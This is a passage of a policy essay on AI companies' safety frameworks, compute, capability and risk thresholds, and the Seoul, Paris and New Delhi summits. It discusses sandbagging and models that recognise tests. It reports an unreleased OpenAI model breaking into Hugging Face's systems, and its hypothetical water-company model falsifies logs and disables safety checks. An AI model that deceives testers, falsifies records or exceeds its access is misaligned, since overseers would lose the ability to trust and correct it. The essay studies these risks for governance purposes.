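| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something else | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

More recent evidence covers fewer companies and shows no improvement among them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine developers using evidence up to 3 June 2026, still lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as signatories that have not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important Chinese developers, never signed.

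Many of the 12 were late or nearly late. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, so only about five can have had one at the start of the year, about six weeks before the deadline. Shortly after the deadline, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the original 16 had not met every part of the promise. Its press release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy (2025), named Meta, xAI and Mistral.

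The companies' central promise in Seoul was that, in extreme cases, they would neither develop nor deploy a model. METR found that nine of the 12 published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six did both: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had written both parts of the promise into a policy.

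### How companies have rewritten them

Even that count soon went out of date. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to publish such a framework, replaced its own with a version that no longer implies a pause if the company cannot keep risks acceptably low.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be unclear, so a model might pass most quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge without anyone being able to show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly. And no single company could provide some of the protections that its more capable models would need, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, which RAND had judged "currently not possible".

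In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse. They argued that a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible alarm, and that a report in which the developer calls the risk too high but defends the release will not have the same effect. On balance, though, they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. The old rules had also given the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps the protections it already had and publishes a report on its overall level of risk every three to six months.

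When Anthropic signed in Seoul, its policy already allowed an exception to the old promise, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, published five months later, widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic thought it had broken its commitments, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic followed the procedure in the Seoul text by publicly explaining its change of approach. But the companies made no exception in Seoul for what their rivals might do, and with this change Anthropic gave up the most important part of the promise it made there.

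The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its outside reviewers nevertheless gave Anthropic's framework a B-minus, the highest of the nine grades. Some revisions have also widened what companies look for. Google DeepMind, for instance, extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

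OpenAI had loosened its rules earlier, in April 2025. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival already had a similar one. OpenAI described the same update as strengthening its requirements for safeguards. In May 2026 it added a separate framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. Companies are now legally required to do some of what they had volunteered to do in Seoul.

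Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that when outsiders think a company has ignored its own framework, no independent body can resolve the dispute before a model goes on sale. Google's framework, for example, calls for fresh evaluations whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro.

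The ministers' list omits cyber capabilities, which provide the clearest case so far of a model reaching a company's top threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any category. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and went ahead with plans to release the model. This is compatible with the Seoul commitments, which call for a halt only if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough, but OpenAI also made that judgment itself. The company was already rewriting its framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after another, unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Four weeks after the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier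 AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing certain kinds of training, and said that the company was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

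## 2024 to early 2025: three ways to draw a threshold

Ministers meeting in Seoul had given themselves until February 2025 to propose thresholds for severe risk. Meanwhile, researchers at Oxford, Berkeley and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, worked on how to set compute, capability and risk thresholds.

### Counting the calculation

A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts as the model processes data. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would therefore take about 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), or a six followed by 24 zeros.

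The hardware provides a second estimate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100, a chip used to train AI models, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would finish training the invented model in a little over three weeks. Real training takes longer because chips seldom run at full speed. But a regulator would have good reason to question the company if it had rented enough chips for ten times as much calculation as it reported.

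The company chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can report the expected number of operations in advance. It has to plan carefully anyway, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about 70 million dollars in computing alone. The cloud provider that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data. A regulator can therefore ask for security measures and a testing plan before the model is trained.

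It is less clear whether a threshold should count compute used after the main training run. Developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. This typically takes about 1% of the original compute, but fine-tuning and other late improvements can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because the same model is fine-tuned many times, often by other companies. They suggested that regulators could instead allow a margin of about tenfold when choosing the threshold.

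### Why the count drifts from danger

More training compute generally lowers a model's loss, a measure of its errors on data. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, and more capable models are usually more dangerous. But the danger also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself, which have nothing to do with how the model was trained. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, called training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

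The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time as researchers find better designs and training methods, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Meanwhile, chips become cheaper and developers spend more on them, so more models cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

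These two trends call for opposite corrections. Lowering the threshold would keep it at the same level of ability, but would also cover start-ups and universities that can barely afford the paperwork. Raising it would keep the number of companies manageable, but would exempt models more capable than those the threshold was meant to catch. Heim and Koessler considered a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest model's compute. Like the word "frontier", such a threshold would depend on how a model compares with the leading ones rather than on how dangerous it is.

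Heim and Koessler also considered adjusting directly for better methods. "Effective compute" is the amount of calculation a model would have needed if methods had not improved since some earlier model. Researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use for the comparison, and a company that published the figure might reveal how much its methods had improved. Heim and Koessler thought companies could use effective compute internally but advised regulators against using it.

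Developers can also give a model more compute after training, while people are using it. The model might work through a problem at length, or produce many answers so that the best can be chosen. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected improvements after training to remain incremental, and thought they were unlikely to let a model match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold might become as powerful as those above it if its users run it with enough compute. The gains level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra compute. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it.

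A regulator cannot simply add this later computation to the total, because the amount depends on what each user does with the model. The extortionist in the water company example might have a model work on the control system for a month while another user only asks it for recipes, yet the training compute would be the same for both.

Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, creates a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning and heavier use after training as ways developers can obtain dangerous abilities while staying below a threshold. It also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

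Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what compute thresholds are for. They wanted regulators to use compute only to choose which models to examine, and to decide on most safeguards after testing those models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pre-select potentially dangerous models.

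The reply answers only half of the criticism. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer loses some time and money on tests and can then drop the precautions. But a small, dangerous model falls below the threshold and is never tested, and distillation and heavier use after training both make such models more likely. The threshold also misses specialised biological tools, which Heim and Koessler noted generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A compute threshold therefore works best alongside another reason to examine a model, such as a worrying test result or a very large number of users.

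### An ability, a test and a safeguard

A workable capability threshold has three parts: a stated ability, a test for it, and a safeguard that the developer must have in place if the model passes the test. In the water company example, the ability was breaking into an industrial control system unaided by an expert. Testers could build a copy of the company's network, let the model attack it 100 times and count how often it reached the chlorine controls. If it succeeded more than five times, the developer would have to limit access to vetted customers and watch for signs of an attack. (These numbers are also invented.)

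All three parts are necessary. Without an agreed test, two companies can disagree about whether the same model has the ability. A developer that finds the ability can carry on as before if no safeguard is required.

For weapons, testers often measure uplift by having two groups of people plan a fictitious attack, one using only the internet and the other also using the model. Specialists score both sets of plans for accuracy and completeness, and the difference between the groups' scores is the estimate of uplift.

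The testers must then decide how to handle uncertainty. Suppose a model raises scores by an average of 15 percentage points, the limit is 25, and so few people took part that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28. The model passes if testers compare the average with the limit, but fails if they compare the top of the range. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises running a larger study when the range overlaps the limit.

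A larger study does not help if the test misses the ability. A successful attack on the copied network proves that the model can carry one out, but a model that fails 100 times may still be able to. Heim and Koessler pointed out that a slight change in the wording of a request can greatly change the result, and that companies may choose the tests that suit them. Users can also add tools or further training that the testers never tried.

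Some of this is fixable. Raman and colleagues recommend giving specialist testers a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and letting them fine-tune it and connect it to other software, as a determined attacker would. Specialist testing is expensive, so they propose starting with standard question sets and bringing in specialists when the scores suggest a dangerous ability.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a harder problem. Raman and colleagues would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it could substantially and persistently deceive its testers, but they did not think anyone could yet detect such deception reliably. As a substitute, they proposed with less confidence that developers should stop scaling up a model once it could tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there was strong evidence that it was aligned. Guessing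 would be right about 50% of the time.

They acknowledged that a model able to recognise a test could get around the 60% rule by answering that question at random too, and scoring 50%. The proposal may also have been too strict to last. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise tests, so applying the rule literally might have stopped work on some of the leading models.

### Limiting the probability of harm

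A risk threshold sets a maximum probability, *p*, that harm of at least size *S* will occur in a given year. Choosing these two numbers is a matter of values as much as engineering, because it means deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for the technology.

Nuclear safety and aviation have used limits of this kind for decades. Under American aviation guidance, any failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets these limits using records of how often pumps, valves and engines fail, but there are no comparable records for AI catastrophes.

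*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how developers and regulators could adapt the method. In the water company example, suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than a 1% chance per year of an attack that cuts off a town's water for at least three weeks, so *S* is three weeks without water and *p* is 0.01. An assessor multiplies the number of serious attempts per year, the share that attackers could not have made without the model, and the chance that such an attempt succeeds. All the figures below are invented.

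| | First estimate | Success ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 20 | 20 |
| Share the model makes possible | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Limit (*p*) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Verdict | Within the limit | Five times over the limit |

The product is strictly an expected number of attacks, but at values this small it nearly equals the probability of at least one. On the first estimate, the model adds one successful attack every 200 years and the developer may release it. If the chance of success is really 5% instead of 0.5%, the same model adds one every 20 years and the developer must hold it back.

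An assessor could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The chance of success depends on how many water companies have control systems reachable from the internet, and on whether anyone reads the alerts at the weekend. The developer can't learn either of these, or the number of extortionists, by testing its model. If each of the three factors could be ten times too high or too low, the estimate could range from one attack in 200,000 years to five attacks a year.

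Real estimates have similar problems. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. If a government had set the limit at once every 1,000 years, the risk could have been either above or below it according to this estimate. Other researchers also strongly disputed the study's assumptions.

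The calculation also omits attacks that criminals would have attempted anyway but that succeed only because of the model, as well as the case where the model switches off the pressure checks to save electricity. According to Raman and colleagues, Koessler and her co-authors recommend a stricter limit when assessors consider fewer scenarios. In the water example, a government that wanted to keep the total risk from a model below 1% would have to set a much lower limit for the one kind of attack counted here.

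### Using risk to choose the ability

Because of these uncertainties, Koessler and colleagues did not want a risk estimate alone to determine whether a company may release a model. They proposed that developers set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

With the same invented numbers, 20 attempts a year and a 0.5% chance of success, the model would reach the limit if it made a tenth of the attempts possible. Testers would then look for the level of ability that would have this effect, perhaps by counting how many amateurs could attack the copied network only with the model. To allow for a tenfold error, they could set the capability threshold at the level that makes a hundredth of the attempts possible.

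This means people make the estimate earlier, though not more accurately. The developer, the government and outside experts can argue about the number of extortionists months before a release, rather than in the last week, when the company has a product ready and a strong incentive to prefer the lower figure. They can also revise the threshold for a stated reason. If the number of attempts doubled, for example, the share that the model could safely make possible would halve.

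A capability threshold set without such a calculation still contains a judgement about acceptable risk, but nobody has written it down. When a company says that its model may help an amateur a little with a virus but not a lot, it has in effect chosen a *p* without stating it. Stating *p* would be useful even if the number were rough.

### Berkeley's attempt at actual limits

Raman and colleagues went further than most by suggesting actual limits. They worked with UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and published a draft in November 2024. After two workshops with people from companies, universities, governments and civil society groups, they published the full recommendations in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

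The draft had covered only intentional misuse. Partly because of feedback from the workshops, the final version also includes harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination and job losses. Its eight categories are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption. The wider scope brought back some of the present harms that critics of the Bletchley summit had raised, but made it harder to find one method that suited every category.

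Raman and colleagues wanted thresholds low enough to leave room for mistakes. They would act when a model caused a "substantial" increase in danger, before the increase became "severe". Like the ministers in Seoul, they thought that some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards. They wanted extra caution with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the developer can't withdraw them after release.

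Their most precise limit concerns CBRN weapons. A model poses an intolerable risk if, at any stage of an attack, it raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points. The same 25-point limit applies if testers score the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan. If testers instead compare people with experts, the limit is halfway between a non-expert's level and an expert's, as long as that is an improvement of at least 10 points.

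The 25-point figure is probably too permissive when the starting chance of success is very low. A model that raised an amateur's chance from 0.1% to 20% would make success 200 times likelier, but the 19.9-point increase would fall within the limit. Raman and colleagues intended their thresholds to be cautious, and 25 points may well be cautious for the quality of a written plan. For the probability of a successful biological attack, a limit on the ratio, or on the resulting risk, would make more sense.

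Other limits are much vaguer. Under economic disruption, a model crosses the line if it can displace so many jobs, without adequate remedies, that large groups of people become destitute. Raman and colleagues wanted to prevent harm, but no laboratory test before release could establish whether a model crosses that line. That would require forecasting the economy and what governments would do for the unemployed. The researchers said that their table covered only some possible outcomes and that regulators would need to add likelihoods and their own tolerance for risk.

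Raman and colleagues also noted that a rich country might withstand damage that would be catastrophic for a poor one, so governments could agree on a probability and still disagree about how large a harm it should apply to.

### What the experts agreed on

The broadest evidence of specialists' views comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the OECD's AI policy group. In September and October 2024, they invited 379 experts (268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it) to respond to 98 statements.

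In all, 166 people took part, though not all answered every question. They scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Selected average scores show that agreement weakened as the questions moved from who should be involved to which method to use.

| Statement, shortened | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
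| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

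Participants strongly rejected thresholds set only by AI companies, yet the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own. Participants also worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44), which suggests that independent checking matters as much as the choice of method.

Compute divided participants more than any other subject. Those outside the private sector tended to agree that compute thresholds should identify models for further scrutiny, averaging 0.79, while those in the private sector averaged −0.17. The gap is unsurprising if some private-sector participants worked for companies that would face the scrutiny. Only about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector were from the private sector.

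Participants mildly supported the proposal from Koessler and colleagues. They agreed more strongly that there were no reliable methods for estimating risk (1.23) and that the limits of current tests made capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release.

The OECD also held a public consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024, with six open questions on its website. Of the 45 participants, 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 19 saw an advantage in being able to use it to assess a model before development and release. Most of those who discussed compute thresholds (26 people) wanted them used alongside other kinds of threshold. Only three thought compute was enough on its own, and four strongly opposed using it.

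These numbers reflect opinion among people who already followed the subject. Nearly half of the survey participants who gave a location were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and they admit that their questions may have implied that thresholds were. Schuett also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the publication that consultation participants recommended most often. The full results came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, so they could not have given the ministers a mandate.

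### Acting now or waiting

Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *AI risk thresholds*, which it wanted governments to act on at the summit. The paper called for interim qualitative thresholds based on abilities such as helping to make biological agents, self-replication and a model's ability to rewrite its own code, together with an upper limit on compute. Experts would later quantify the thresholds where they could, and governments would revise them as the science improved. CFG argued that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for certainty with no standards in place.

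Its precedents were radiology and food safety, where regulators have relied on expert consensus when experimental data was scarce. AI is a harder case because there is no unit for measuring its danger. Scientists can measure a dose of radiation or the amount of a chemical in a meal, even when they are unsure what a small amount does to people. Raman and colleagues reached the same conclusion as the think tank for a different reason. They called for "good, not perfect" thresholds because a catastrophe is much worse than an unnecessary precaution.

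There are serious reasons to wait. A poor threshold can create false confidence, because a company can truthfully say that its model is within a limit that means very little. A measure may also become less useful once companies have a reason to do well on it (Goodhart's law), and most of the surveyed experts expected this to affect thresholds. Governments may also find a bad rule hard to remove after companies have built their procedures around it. Some participants in the survey and consultation doubted that thresholds were suitable at all while the methods were so weak.

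The strength of this argument depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. A possible tenfold error in the water company calculation is a good reason not to let it trigger an automatic ban, but a much weaker reason not to require another month of testing. Heim and Koessler sensibly proposed attaching light, reversible duties to crude measures and saving burdensome, irreversible ones for better measures. Under that rule, governments could have agreed in early 2025 on compute thresholds for notification and capability thresholds for extra testing, and left limits on probability until later.

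Waiting for a shared threshold also leaves each company to decide by its own standard whether the risk of releasing a model is acceptable. Better measurement might have justified the delay if governments had agreed on who would produce it and by when. They adopted no thresholds in Paris, not even interim ones.

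## 2025 to early 2026: summits turn to opportunity

Ministers in Seoul had promised threshold proposals by the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi a year later and opened it to 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Governments adopted a joint text at each summit but did not mention catastrophic harm, severe risks or thresholds in either.

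### The words that disappeared

In Paris, governments agreed a statement "on inclusive and sustainable artificial intelligence for people and the planet". They wanted more countries to have access to AI, and they wanted it to be ethical, "safe" and "secure and trustworthy", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The word "safe" does not specify which harms to prevent. In a short passage on trust and safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. The statement therefore covered disinformation, which Britain had kept off the main agenda at Bletchley, but not biological weapons or loss of control.

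The New Delhi Declaration, reproduced in full in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), is vaguer still. It does not contain the words "safety", "harm", "frontier" or "risk", the last of which appeared 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent", whereas in 2026, in a sentence with nearly the same structure, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

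| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term for the worst harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" | None | None |
| Dangerous capabilities | Unspecified, with concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | None | None |
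| Thresholds | None | Proposals promised before Paris | None | None |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The ministers in Seoul had promised only an "ambition" on thresholds and put nobody in charge of the work, so no government had to explain what had happened to them. The companies were still committed to publishing safety frameworks, but CSIS noted that none presented its framework at the Paris summit, where they promoted new products instead.

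In New Delhi, leading AI companies signed new voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Testing in more languages could help with safety, because a model may refuse a request in English but grant it in another language. The companies' stated aim, however, was to make their models more useful outside English-speaking markets. Time observed that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on risk.

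The weak wording in New Delhi was in place at least nine days before the governments met, so last-minute negotiations did not produce it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated to European delegations on 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word. Any effort to get stronger language had already failed by then.

### Two refusals in Paris

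By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris statement, including China, India and France. The United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries that had done the most to start work on frontier risk, refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons.

The Americans reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President Vance (2025) disagreed more broadly in his summit speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also attacked European rules on "so-called misinformation" as a route to censorship, although misinformation was the one AI risk that the Paris signatories had singled out.

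A government spokesperson said Britain refused to sign because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

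The British objection was reasonable, since the Paris signatories had dropped the weapons clause that British ministers helped to agree in Seoul. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention national security. Either the government had lowered its standard, or its objection to the Paris text had never been only about security.

### Why rivals could agree in New Delhi

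The declaration initially had 88 endorsements. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia first. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

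The United States signed even though the head of its delegation had rejected "global governance of AI" outright that same week. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI governance "must be local" and told other countries not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

Much of the explanation is in the text, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The governments agreed to respect national sovereignty and praised "industry-led voluntary measures". They left out the words "inclusive" and "diversity", which the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris, and treated AI's demand for energy mainly as a matter of efficiency. Brookings concluded that Washington might be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

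The United States was also promoting its technology abroad. Kratsios announced loans, a standards initiative and a corps of technical volunteers to help other countries adopt American chips and models, and at the same summit India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. Rejecting the summit declaration would have been awkward while the United States was seeking India's cooperation.

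China's endorsement is harder to explain. Time described the country as all but absent from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. China had also signed in Paris, so endorsing the New Delhi text was not a change of policy. It probably signed because the text required no concessions. Nobody in New Delhi proposed checks that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that China cannot accept such checks.

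### The case for the turn

For most of the governments in New Delhi, the most immediate danger was having no say over AI and little use of it. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital running AI needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because an outside supplier might withdraw the service. Brookings describes a widespread fear of being excluded from AI by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. It cites India's effort to serve people in 22 languages as an example of what governments wanted instead.

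Kratsios tied this fear to the earlier summits. He said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" inhibits competition, entrenches the leading companies and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". Safety tests and paperwork cost a small firm about as much as a large one, so they are a heavier burden on the small firm. Vance had made the same point in Paris on behalf of start-ups and graduate students. Kratsios also worried that officials would use safety as a pretext for "tyrannical control", and that fear might lead the world to give up AI as it had largely given up nuclear power.

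The argument about access is strong, but it doesn't justify the omissions. The Bletchley declaration covered both "bridging the digital divide" and catastrophic harm, and the ministers in Seoul gave safety, innovation and inclusivity a section each. A government can ask for cheaper computing power and also say that no model should help a terrorist make a virus. Poorer countries have particular reason to address catastrophic harm, because they have fewer hospital beds and smaller reserves to cope with a disaster that began elsewhere.

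The fear of stifling innovation is a better reason to oppose licences for AI than to leave its dangers out of a declaration. Describing a danger places no burden on start-ups, though it might lead to rules that do, which the American government seems to have wanted to prevent. Nuclear power is also an awkward precedent for Kratsios, because accidents did much to turn the public against it. If the AI industry wants to avoid a similar loss of public support, it has an interest in preventing its first serious accident.

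Doubt about speculative risks was the most defensible part of the case in February 2025. Loss of control was still hypothetical, and nobody had yet shown that a model gave an amateur much real help with a weapon. But this doubt depended on the available evidence, which could change. When Kratsios repeated it in New Delhi, companies and government testers had another year of results, so he needed to offer new support for it, and he did not.

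Some who welcomed the turn to opportunity still wanted rules. At the Paris summit, President Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI, but he also said, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

### Too general to protect anyone

The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Critics of the Bletchley summit had used the same words in 2023 for the opposite reason, that it focused too much on remote dangers.

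At the Paris summit, according to CSIS, leaders on the main stage talked about investment and adoption, while researchers and campaigners discussed loss of human control at some of the roughly 100 side events. The New Delhi summit was similarly divided. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, told Nolan that people there had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

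The stronger texts were not binding and had not protected anyone either, but their specific wording gave outsiders questions to put to the people who endorsed them. After Seoul, a journalist could ask a minister whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and what the government had done to find out. In the water company example, an engineer who caught the model writing false readings into the log could have pointed to the Seoul clause on deception. The closest the New Delhi Declaration comes is recognizing "the importance of security in AI systems", which could easily mean only keeping hackers out of the model.

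The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful. He told Nolan that "any commitments at all" from the companies were a good sign, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments. There was little support for this hope in the record so far, since each summit after Seoul had produced less on safety than the one before. Some European officials had been less hopeful after Paris and told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits.

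Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States also renamed its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept working, and Brookings noted that the American centre still convened an international network of such institutes, so technical cooperation on testing continued with less political attention.

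### Scientists keep naming the danger

The *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment that the governments at Bletchley had commissioned, still used the vocabulary of 2023. Its first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit and sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The second edition, in February 2026, kept the same three headings.

In the water company example, the extortionist's attack is malicious use and the switched-off pressure checks are a malfunction. The writers also counted loss of control as a malfunction, the extreme case of a system doing what nobody wanted. Systemic risks come from the way a whole society uses AI. If 300 water companies relied on the same model, one fault could cut off water to 300 towns at once. Wilkinson and colleagues give a similar warning about banking, healthcare and food distribution.

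This scheme is wider than either the British or their critics had wanted in 2023. It covers both unemployment and engineered viruses without ranking them. It does not set a threshold for "catastrophic" harm or give a probability for it.

The International AI Safety Report acknowledged how much was still unknown. According to the 2025 edition, some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to deserve attention. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warned that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. Brookings found the new edition "notably concrete" about testing and mitigation methods, and clear about immature benchmarks and gaps in the evidence.

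Bengio presented these findings at the New Delhi summit, where governments then adopted a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". The experts' mandate was only to describe the evidence, and they left governments to decide how much danger was acceptable.

Another group of scientists did propose limits. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers from China and Western countries, among them Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, they agreed on five red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do:

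- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
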